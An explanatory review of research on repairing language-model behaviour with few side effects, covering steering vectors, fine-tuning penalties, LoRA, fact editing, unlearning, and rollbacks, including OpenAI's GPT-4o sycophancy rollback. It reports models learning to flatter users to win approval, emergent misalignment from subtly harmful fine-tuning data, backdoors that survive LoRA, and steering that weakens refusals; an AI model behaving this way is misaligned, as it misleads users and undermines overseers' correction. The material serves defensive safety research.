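Measuring a whole matrix took about 128,000 answers per model. Cosine similarity between steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting the results, predicts them only weakly. The shortcut rests on the assumption that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. But the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, so it can't predict pairs in which A's effect on B and B's effect on A have opposite signs. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation. Raj also found a weak relationship in 1,176 measurements. Cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect of one vector on another behaviour, but almost none (0.04) with the size of the effect when he ignored the signs.

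Steering for an unrelated trait can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Researchers disagree about whether a vector's cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction predicts this. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite an earlier finding that more similar vectors do more harm. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity and the measured change in refusal. The two findings come from different models, traits and tests of refusal, so each may hold for the cases it covers. Until someone resolves this, low similarity isn't good evidence that a vector is safe.

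Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast, which uses only text from the unsteered model. They fit a probe rⱼ for each behaviour j a few layers after the point where they steer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at the later layer from those at the earlier one. The predicted effect of steering vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ.

The matrix W estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe shows whether the result looks like more or less of behaviour j. The forecast treats the two behaviours differently, so it can have opposite signs in the two directions. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, and it works even for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

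For a new steering vector, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement on other data gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast captures only part of what could be predicted. These figures exclude behaviours that the probes couldn't recognise reliably, between a third and almost half of the 67. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

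The forecast was less useful for finding the largest side effects. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity to other steering vectors worked better, because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering. A developer who steers the same model repeatedly can keep a list of its sensitive behaviours, test those every time, and use the forecast to decide whether to look for an increase or a decrease.

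Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asks a similar question about SAE features. Developers often have several candidate features to steer with, and it would help to know which one will disturb the model least. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured the consistency and spread of their effects. Consistency is whether a feature changed the next-token scores in the same way in different contexts. Spread is the number of later features that moved by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

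Duan then tried to predict both from properties he could compute without steering, such as how many other features point in nearly the same direction, how often features are active together, and how strongly a feature directly affects the output tokens. His predictions of how many later features moved had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 with the measurements. To test whether the predictions help in practice, he selected the features with the best and worst predicted scores and steered them in new contexts.

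| Model | Strongest single predictor | More consistent? | Less spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding by features with similar directions | Yes | Yes, 13% less |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output tokens | Yes | Not significant |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the vector that detects the feature | Not significant | Yes, 4% less |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on output tokens | Not significant | Yes, 26% less |

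A developer could apply the general method to a new model but would have to refit the predictor, because different properties matter in different models. The table compares the best features with the worst, so the benefit over choosing at random is smaller. In GPT-2 small, for example, the gain in consistency over random features was less than half the gain over the worst ones. Each group also had only 25 to 32 features.

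Spread measures changes inside the model, and a feature that changes few others can still change one that matters. A feature with low spread also may not produce the behaviour the developer wants. Duan's screening is therefore best used to shorten a list of features that already produce that behaviour, before testing the remaining ones on the model's actual answers.

### Choosing a less costly shift

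Many different shifts in the activations can produce the same change in the target, and some do less damage than others. Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, and a shift (δ₁, δ₂) must achieve one unit along (1, 1), meaning that δ₁ + δ₂ = 1. Moving the second coordinate is nine times as costly as moving the first, so the cost is

δ₁² + 9δ₂².

The obvious choice is the equal shift (0.5, 0.5), which costs 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The shift (0.9, 0.1) achieves the same unit and costs only 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. No other shift is cheaper, because at this point a small further change in either coordinate costs the same: 2 × 0.9 = 18 × 0.1. With more coordinates, and a matrix Σ that holds the costs, the cheapest shift that achieves one unit along v is

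δ = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The less damaging shift in the example is the longer one, at 0.91 compared with 0.71. Minimising the size of the shift therefore doesn't necessarily minimise the damage.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, apply this idea to language models. They estimate the costs from the model's activations h on ordinary text, as Σ = E[hhᵀ]. This makes it expensive to move along directions in which the activations are usually large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions for many purposes. The cost of replacing an activation h with a new one x is

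J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

The method also keeps the length of the activation unchanged and fixes the angle between the new activation and the steering direction. Many activations meet both conditions. The algorithm starts with the one reached by rotating the original activation h towards the steering direction, then moves in small steps towards one with a lower value of the objective function. The steered model generated text 0.9% to 4.0% more slowly than the unsteered one.

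On Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between the calculated cost and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This supports the formula less than it seems to, because the researchers varied the steering strength. Stronger steering raises almost any measure of disturbance and lowers accuracy, so the length of the shift alone might have correlated nearly as well.

At the same level of steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher than with plain vector addition. But most of that gain seems to come from rotating the activations rather than from weighting the costs. Rotation without the weights gave almost the same average accuracy in the four models tested. The weighted method was better by about 0.3 points in two of them and worse by 0.3 and 0.02 points in the others. Its GSM8K scores were higher in all four, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. That is interesting because steering reduced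 GSM8K scores so badly in Raj's experiment, but the benchmark had only 100 questions, so the result needs a larger test.

The choice of Σ may also leave important abilities unprotected. If a model rarely uses a direction, moving activations along it counts as doing little damage, even if that direction matters a great deal in a medical emergency. A developer can partly correct for this by estimating Σ from text about the subjects that most need protection.

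### Steering only when it is needed

Another way to limit the damage is to leave the activations alone when the target behaviour isn't at issue. The developer adds a gate g, which depends on the current activations and lies between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + α g(h) v.

A gate could turn steering on only when it is needed, for example when a probe detects that the user has stated a false belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that constant steering lowers accuracy on unrelated questions by 5 points, and that the gate wrongly opens on 4% of them. If steering harms those questions no more than the rest, the average loss falls to 0.2 points. Accuracy still drops by the full amount on the questions where the gate opens, and the target behaviour persists wherever the gate fails to open. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier methods of this kind that add steering towards refusal only when a prompt is malicious.

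PSR, the method behind two rows of the SteerScope table, has a learned gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. The results don't show that the gate reduces damage. The single-layer version, S-PSR, had a smaller effect on English requests than RePS, which has no gate, and lost more relevance and fluency. A-PSR, which differs from S-PSR mainly in acting at every layer, did much better. However, in SteerScope every answer is supposed to include the concept, so it doesn't test the main advantage of a gate, which is leaving most answers unchanged. A fair test would mix prompts that call for the correction with a larger number that don't, and measure the damage on each group separately.

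### Removing the harmful part of a vector

When a vector has one known side effect, a developer can try to remove the part that causes it. Li and Kasneci do this for vectors that weaken refusals. They look for a direction r̂, of length 1, and subtract the vector's component along it:

v* = v − (r̂ · v) r̂.

Removing the direction already known to control refusal didn't reliably solve the problem, because several directions contribute to refusal and a given vector may disturb a different one. Li and Kasneci therefore use gradient descent to learn r̂, the direction to remove, by minimising the drop in refusals on harmful requests under two constraints. On prompts that call for the steered trait, outputs must stay close, in KL divergence, to those under the original vector. On harmless requests, the probability of refusal must not rise above that of the unsteered model.

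They enforce the limits by adding them to the quantity that training minimises:

L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_refusal − ε_f).

If the corrected vector breaks a limit, the corresponding weight λ rises, and that limit counts for more in training. If the vector is within the limit, λ falls. The developer only has to set the tolerances εₑ and ε_f, and doesn't need to guess in advance how to weigh refusals against a loss of steering effect.

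Li and Kasneci tested this on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and three steered traits, including self-awareness. They report that the corrected vectors largely restored refusals and kept the intended effect, with little increase in over-refusal. So in these cases the harmful part of the vector was mostly separate from the useful part, but in Nadaf's experiment the harmful and the wanted behaviour disappeared together.

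The correction also covers only the side effects written into it. None of its three terms protects mathematics or fluency on unrelated requests, so a corrected vector may still do the kinds of damage that SteerScope and Raj measured. A developer could add a limit for each, but this would require more training examples and make it harder to find a direction that satisfies every limit.

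## How can the weights be changed without losing other abilities?

A developer can change a model's weights and keep most of its other abilities if the training protects them. One effective method is to penalise the model when its predictions on general text move away from the original model's. Editing the weights by formula is quicker and can work well for a few thousand facts, but damage to other abilities grows as the edits add up. Unlike activation steering, a change to the weights adds no computation when the model runs, but the developer can't reduce its strength afterwards for some requests.

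### Penalising drift from the original model

Corrective fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. On its own, this does nothing to protect other behaviours, so the developer adds a penalty:

L(θ) = L_fix(θ) + λ E[ KL( f₀(· | x) ‖ f_θ(· | x) ) ].

f₀ is the original model and f_θ is the model in training, as in the penalty that Zhao and colleagues used to stop goblins spreading beyond one prompt. L_fix is the ordinary loss on the corrective examples, E is the average over general text x unrelated to the fix, and the weight λ controls how strongly drift from the original model is penalized. A simpler alternative, called replay, mixes general examples into the training data and trains on them in the usual way.

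Outsiders rarely have a model's original training text, but Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the model can generate a substitute. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text such as research titles, Python code and an essay on Cinderella. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on general text almost eliminated this loss, whether the text came from the model itself or from OLMo 3's training data.

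Replaying the OLMo text without the KL penalty caused more forgetting than using no protection. This may be because ordinary replay trains the model to learn the new text, while the penalty only trains it to keep its predictions as they were.

The penalty can't help much when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss. Companies train some small commercial models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so these may be harder to correct safely than larger ones.

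Developers already use replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that included some of its original post-training data and new answers written by the unmodified model. The new answers let the developers choose which abilities to protect, such as chat or instruction following.

Replay can also slow the learning of the intended task. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports training a Qwen2.5 model on Brazil's clinical guidelines. Without replay, the model's average score on five other tests fell by 1.9 points. When half of the training mixture was English web text, the average fell by 1.4 points, but the model scored 63.8 instead of 69.6 on one test of the guidelines. Most of the five other tests were Brazilian, so the English web text may have preserved abilities that they didn't measure.

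### What the defences cost in learning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several defences under the same conditions in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. A good defence had to prevent broad misalignment and still let the model learn from the data, because companies that sell fine-tuning can't use a defence that blocks their customers' training.

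Two other tests measured learning on harmless tasks. In OpSwap, the model simplifies algebra in which the symbols have swapped meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. In the other test, a 3-billion-parameter model learned GSM8K word problems by reinforcement learning. The first three columns of figures below are averages over the four harmful datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | OpSwap, hardest level | Maths after reinforcement learning |
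|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| 5% random chat data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected chat data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 38.5% | not reported |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment but completely prevented the model from learning the swapped symbols. One likely reason is that Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning data instead of on general text, so it applied to exactly the prompts where the new model was supposed to differ from the old one. The penalty didn't prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, where the score rose from 0% to 44.6%, slightly higher than with no defence. It therefore seems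 to block learning when a task contradicts what the model already does, which a correction often has to do.

Preventative steering worked well in supervised fine-tuning but failed in reinforcement learning, where the model finished below its starting score of 66.3%. During reinforcement learning, the model has to write good answers to earn a reward, and adding an "evil" vector presumably made this harder.

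Mixing in selected chat data had the best overall results. To choose the examples, the researchers used models that they had already made misaligned with other datasets. They scored each example d by

s(d) = [L_mis(d) − L_good(d)] / [L_good(d) + ε],

where L_mis is the misaligned models' average loss on the answer, L_good is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means that a well-behaved model would readily give this answer and a misaligned one wouldn't. Many top-scoring examples were refusals, which made the trained model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

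Most of these figures come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Whether the third column shows a drawback depends on the developer's aim. If the harmful answers got into the data by accident, the KL penalty's lower figure is an advantage.

### Training on answers the model might have given

Many sets of answers can teach the same correction, but some change the model more than others. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in its usual wording 36% of the time, and correctly in an unusual wording 4% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer tends to increase both wordings in proportion, to 90% and 10%. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that contains only the unusual wording pushes that wording towards 100%. Both methods make the model always right, but KL(new ‖ old) is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.9 after reinforcement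 learning and ln(1/0.04) ≈ 3.2 after fine-tuning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this explains why reinforcement learning often does less damage than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with both methods and many settings. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on six benchmarks of other abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

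The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the size of the change to the weights explained at most 58%. When the correct labels for the images were chosen to move the model as little as possible, supervised fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of answers used for training therefore matters more for forgetting than the training algorithm.

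A developer can apply this without a full reinforcement learning system by sampling answers from the model, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on those. In the chemistry task, an equivalent method preserved older abilities about as well as GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. But this approach can't teach an answer that the model never gives.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the idea that reinforcement learning is safe by default. They trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts, and found severe forgetting. The usual KL penalty, computed on the current task, didn't prevent it and made the model learn less. Their explanation is that what matters is drift on the old tasks' prompts. If an old task's reward runs from 0 to 1, its average can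 change by at most

√(H·D/2),

where H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With H = 100 and D = 0.0002, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. With D = 0.02, the limit is 100 points and guarantees nothing.

These findings are compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues compared training runs that started from the same model and learned the same task, and found that models that drifted more on the new task also forgot more. The new-task KL is therefore useful for choosing between runs, but a model can satisfy a penalty on it by learning less. To protect an ability, the developer needs to apply the penalty to text that uses that ability. When no such text is available, Luo and colleagues propose penalising changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, and they report that this reduced forgetting at three model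 sizes.

### When the model teaches itself

Developers often have example answers but no reward. For this case, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation, which uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and an example answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions at each token towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on answers it wrote itself, they stay close to what the model would already produce.

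In a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with the example in view. The model with the example in view, which serves as the teacher in self-distillation, was closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the examples (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26). In another test, the researchers trained a reasoning model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened its answers and reduced accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

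Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 2.5 times as much computation. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt. It also worked poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason in writing when it didn't already do so. Some student models copied phrases that made sense only with the example or text in the teacher's prompt, such as "Based on the text..." at the start of an answer.

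Researchers disagree about how well self-distillation protects older abilities in long training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a version in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. It reported that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on one set of coding problems. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO did better at first, scoring 56.4% on the mathematics test to GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%, while GRPO scored higher in every category than the model had before this training. When the SDPO teacher's weights followed the student's more quickly, the model collapsed almost completely.

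The likely cause is that SDPO corrects every token, so it also reinforces the teacher's quirks, and a teacher that copies the student passes them back to it. Wang and colleagues partly fixed this by updating the teacher only every ten steps. This schedule matched the fast-moving teacher's overall rate of updating and raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3% to 71.8%.

The results also suggest looking for side effects on tasks moderately similar to the training task, where SDPO did the most harm. After mathematics training, for example, accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 62.9% to 58.7% with SDPO but hardly changed with GRPO. Performance mostly improved on tasks that were very similar to the training task or very different from it.

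### Low-rank updates

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular way to fine-tune cheaply, and developers often expect it to limit damage too. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank r is 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The evidence that LoRA protects other abilities is mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA, compared with 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA learned less overall, with a final average accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

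In other experiments, models trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones. In the Brazilian healthcare study, the LoRA model learned the guidelines less well and lost 6.0 points on other tests, compared with 1.9 for full fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught mathematics to a model with 205 million parameters. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss of earlier abilities with plain LoRA. Adding a penalty for changing the weights those abilities depended on reduced the loss, but the model then learned less, or learned more slowly.

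A low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not the size of the change. Even one direction can be enough to change behaviour broadly. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments in which a rank-one adapter in a few layers caused emergent misalignment in a model with half a billion parameters.

LoRA may also leave the target behaviour in place. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Full fine-tuning on another task can overwrite a backdoor, whereas LoRA often preserves it. A developer who uses LoRA to correct a behaviour therefore needs to check whether the prompts that used to trigger it still do, as well as testing general ability.

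### Editing a fact by formula

Model editing computes a change to the weights directly. Meng and colleagues introduced its best-known early methods, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT in 2023. These methods treat certain layers in the middle of the model as a lookup table. The words "Eiffel Tower" produce a vector k, called the key, and a weight matrix W turns it into Wk, a value that makes "Paris" a likely answer. To move the tower to Rome, the editor finds a value v* that makes "Rome" likely and adds a correction to W. In its simplest form, this correction is

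Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk),

so that (W + Δ)k = v*. ROME makes one such change at a time. MEMIT calculates changes for many facts together and spreads them over several layers.

The correction also affects any other key that overlaps with k. Take a protected input with key (1, 0) and an edited input with key (0.6, 0.8), and let r = v* − Wk be the desired change in the output. The simple correction is Δ = r(0.6, 0.8). It changes the output for the edited input by

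0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 times r,

as intended. But it also changes the output for the protected input by 0.6r, so 60% of the edit leaks.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a way to prevent this. Its algorithm collects keys for facts that should stay the same, finds directions in which these keys have almost no component, and allows edits only along those directions. In the example, the only direction left is (0, 1). The projected correction is Δ = r(0, 1.25), because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. It has no effect on the protected input, but its norm is 1.25 times that of the unprojected correction.

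The larger, projected correction can do more damage to unprotected inputs. An input with key (0, 1) would change by 0.8r under the simple correction and by 1.25r under the projected one. The projected correction also grows quickly as the edited and protected keys become more similar. If their cosine similarity is c, its norm is 1/√(1 − c²) times that of the simple correction, which is about 3.2 times for c = 0.95 and 7.1 times for c = 0.99. Each independent protected key also removes one direction available for edits, so a second one in this example would make any edit impossible.

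*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) tested the method with up to 10,000 successive edits, whereas the original tests stopped at 3,000. The table gives its results for Llama3-8B on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. Each test checks to which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Number of edits | Edited facts | Edited facts, reworded | Neighbouring facts that should stay the same |
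|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

After 2,000 edits, almost all the new facts were in place, but the score for neighbouring facts had fallen by 20 points. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and the neighbouring facts closely resemble the edited ones. By 5,000 edits, the results were no better than guessing. General abilities declined more gradually. The model's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the end, and its ability to tell harmless requests from unsafe ones on XSTest dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

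The exact number of edits that breaks a model is uncertain. GPT-J, an older model, scored 48% on edited facts after 5,000 edits and 98% after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't explain this recovery, which may be an error in the evaluation. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when the models preferred the right answers. They fixed one fault in the text-generation code, but the incoherence after editing remained, so either the edits or another fault in the code could be responsible.

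How well the method works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the new answer above the old one for 99.8% of edited facts, and its score for neighbouring facts fell by only 4 points. Editing largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, one suspected reason is an extra step that rescales the layer's output, so a correction to the weights no longer has the effect the formula assumes.

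Even a successful edit may leave related facts unchanged. A model that has learned the name of a company's new chief executive should also change its answer about where the company's chief executive went to university. The rewording test in the table doesn't check this. The 2023 benchmark MQuAKE checks it with questions that require several steps, and the editing methods of that time did badly on it.

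Training can help a model apply new information more widely. Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters that had happened after its original training, then asked questions that depended on the new facts without naming them, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid. The model answered 80% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 98% after self-distillation. Replacing an old fact may be harder than adding a new one, because the model also has to stop using everything that followed from the old fact.

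### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or an ability from a trained model. The usual objective has two parts,

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) + λ L_forget(θ).

The retain loss is low when the model still does well on material it should keep, and it can include a KL penalty like the one above. The forget loss is low when the model does badly on material it should lose. A developer can lower the forget loss by reversing ordinary training so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. This process has no natural stopping point, because the probability can always fall further, and the model may become incoherent as it does.

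*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses a forget loss that trains the model to make every next token equally likely. It measures closeness to this target by the average entropy of the next-token distribution, and counts an input as forgotten when the entropy reaches 5.0, equivalent to an even choice among about 150 tokens. Responses that meet this threshold are almost always gibberish. This removes the information from the answer, but a user with a legitimate question gets nonsense instead of a refusal or a pointer to safer information.

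Unlearning a subject is most likely to damage knowledge of closely related subjects, because they share many of the same words and internal directions. If the retain data consists of general conversation, the training objective does not protect ordinary virology while the model unlearns dangerous virology. The developer therefore needs retain data from neighbouring fields, and separate test questions from the same fields. Some losses appear in only one kind of output. For example, the model that had unlearned Harry Potter became worse at completing unrelated sentences.

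A model that scores low on a subject after unlearning may still have the knowledge and have only learned not to express it. In that case, a few hundred steps of further training may recover it, as with the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues compared with data filtering. A better test is to compare how much training the unlearned model and a model that never had the knowledge need to reach a given score. If both need the same amount, the knowledge was probably removed, but if the unlearned model needs a tenth as much, most of the knowledge was still there.

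### Weight arithmetic and selective repair

Weight arithmetic applies the idea of a steering vector to the weights. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a trait and another to show its opposite, which gives weights θ⁺ and θ⁻. The difference w = θ⁺ − θ⁻ is a direction for the trait, and subtracting a multiple of it from the original weights should reduce the trait:

θ′ = θ₀ − αw.

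As with a steering vector, the subtraction cancels much of what the two copies share, and the developer can adjust α without retraining.

In early tests on sycophancy, weight steering changed the content of answers in unfamiliar situations more than activation steering did, which mainly changed their tone. Developers can also use the same weight direction to check whether a training run is moving the weights towards "evil" before anyone finds a prompt that produces bad behaviour. But the tests for side effects used only narrow multiple-choice questions. In a small, informal, independent check, using weight steering to reduce a model's deference to authority also reduced its concern for care, by about half as much. An engineered prompt reduced both more, in about the same proportion.

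Selective repair changes only the parts of the model that seem most responsible for a fault. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) located the components where toxic behaviour was concentrated in three GPT-family models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters, and targeted its updates at them. Combined with a KL penalty, the method reduced toxicity by 88.7% and raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 11%. The paper reports that the method was 43.6% more effective than DPO and caused 46% less disruption.

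An 11% rise in perplexity adds ln 1.11 ≈ 0.10 nats to the average loss per token. Like an average KL divergence, this average can hide a serious decline in a few subjects, so a developer would also need to test particular abilities. The comparison with DPO doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right components, because a KL penalty alone can prevent a good deal of damage. Applying the same penalised update to randomly chosen components would separate the effect of the choice from that of the penalty.

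## When is it better to use a prompt, a filter or a rollback?

A developer who has to act within hours, or who doesn't yet know what caused a fault, usually does best to avoid editing or retraining the model. The developer can instead add an instruction to the system prompt, screen inputs or outputs with a classifier, route some requests to another model, or withdraw the faulty update. A developer who finds the fault before release can also withhold the model. These controls are easy to undo, but they leave the cause in place, so the fault can return under another prompt or in the next model trained with the same data and rewards.

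| Lever | Time to take effect | How to undo it | Main cost to users | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt instruction | Minutes to hours | Delete the line | Side effects in every conversation that carries the prompt | The habit itself, which can appear under other prompts |
| Classifier on inputs or outputs | Days or more if it needs training | Switch it off or move its threshold | False refusals, higher running costs | The model's readiness to give the blocked answer |
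| Routing to another model | Hours, if a suitable model is already running | Change the rule | Weaker or slower answers to some requests | The first model, on every request the rule misses |
| Rollback of an update | About a day for GPT-4o | Release the update again | Loss of the update's improvements | The data or reward that caused the fault |
| Withholding a release | At once | Release the model | A longer wait for new abilities | Any harm the model does inside the company |

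Apart from the figure for GPT-4o, the times are rough estimates.

A prompt instruction suits a fault that the model can suppress when told to, such as the goblins in Codex. It affects only the conversations that include it, so a patch to ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't help a company that uses the same model with its own prompt. It also needs as much testing as any other intervention, as the word limits in Claude Code showed.

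### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have made the service unstable.

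OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed an adjustment to the default personality that relied too much on short-term feedback. In the second, dated 2 May, it suspected the new reward for thumbs-up clicks in combination with other changes, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI had also seen cases where the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general. Neither account reports an experiment that separates these causes, such as repeating the training without the new reward.

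Before the launch, several expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its metrics were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tries the new model, and OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The company had just added the same kind of feedback to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to score well. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting the quirks of the people who judge it. A useful test would have needed a measure that flattery couldn't raise, such as how often the model corrects a user's false claim.

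The prompt patch targeted one behaviour and kept the rest of the update, but OpenAI wrote it over a weekend and gives no figures for its effect. The rollback discarded every change in the update, including any improvements. But it restored a model that OpenAI already knew from wide use, so new side effects were unlikely. A rollback also works when nobody has found the cause. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, some of them for deeply personal advice, these advantages clearly outweighed the lost improvements.

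The case for a rollback would be weaker if the developer knew the cause. Removing one faulty reward and training again could keep the other improvements, though it would take longer and the new model would need its own tests. The rollback gave OpenAI time to test such fixes, including changes to its training and to how it weighs feedback. It was still testing them when it published its first account, after the rollback was complete.

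OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, to try some models with volunteers before launch, and to treat problems of personality, deception or reliability as grounds for blocking a release even when the A/B results looked good. By September 2026, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model before its own staff used it. In 2025 it also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. The goblins were later most common in one such setting, Nerdy.

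### What a filter costs

A classifier leaves the model's answers alone unless it detects something forbidden, whereas a change to the prompt affects every user. This makes classifiers attractive for rare and serious misuse. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on their drawbacks.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, fine-tuned language models to recognise requests and answers about weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Another model wrote examples of both kinds to train the classifiers. The list of permitted topics was essential for limiting false refusals because it gave the classifiers harmless examples close to the forbidden ones. One classifier checks the request. A second scores the answer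 after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold, so a user may see an answer break off partway.

The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, the researchers extended the list of permitted topics and looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while raising false refusals by no more than 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations. They set looser limits of 5% or 5 points on single requests and on a test of over-refusal.

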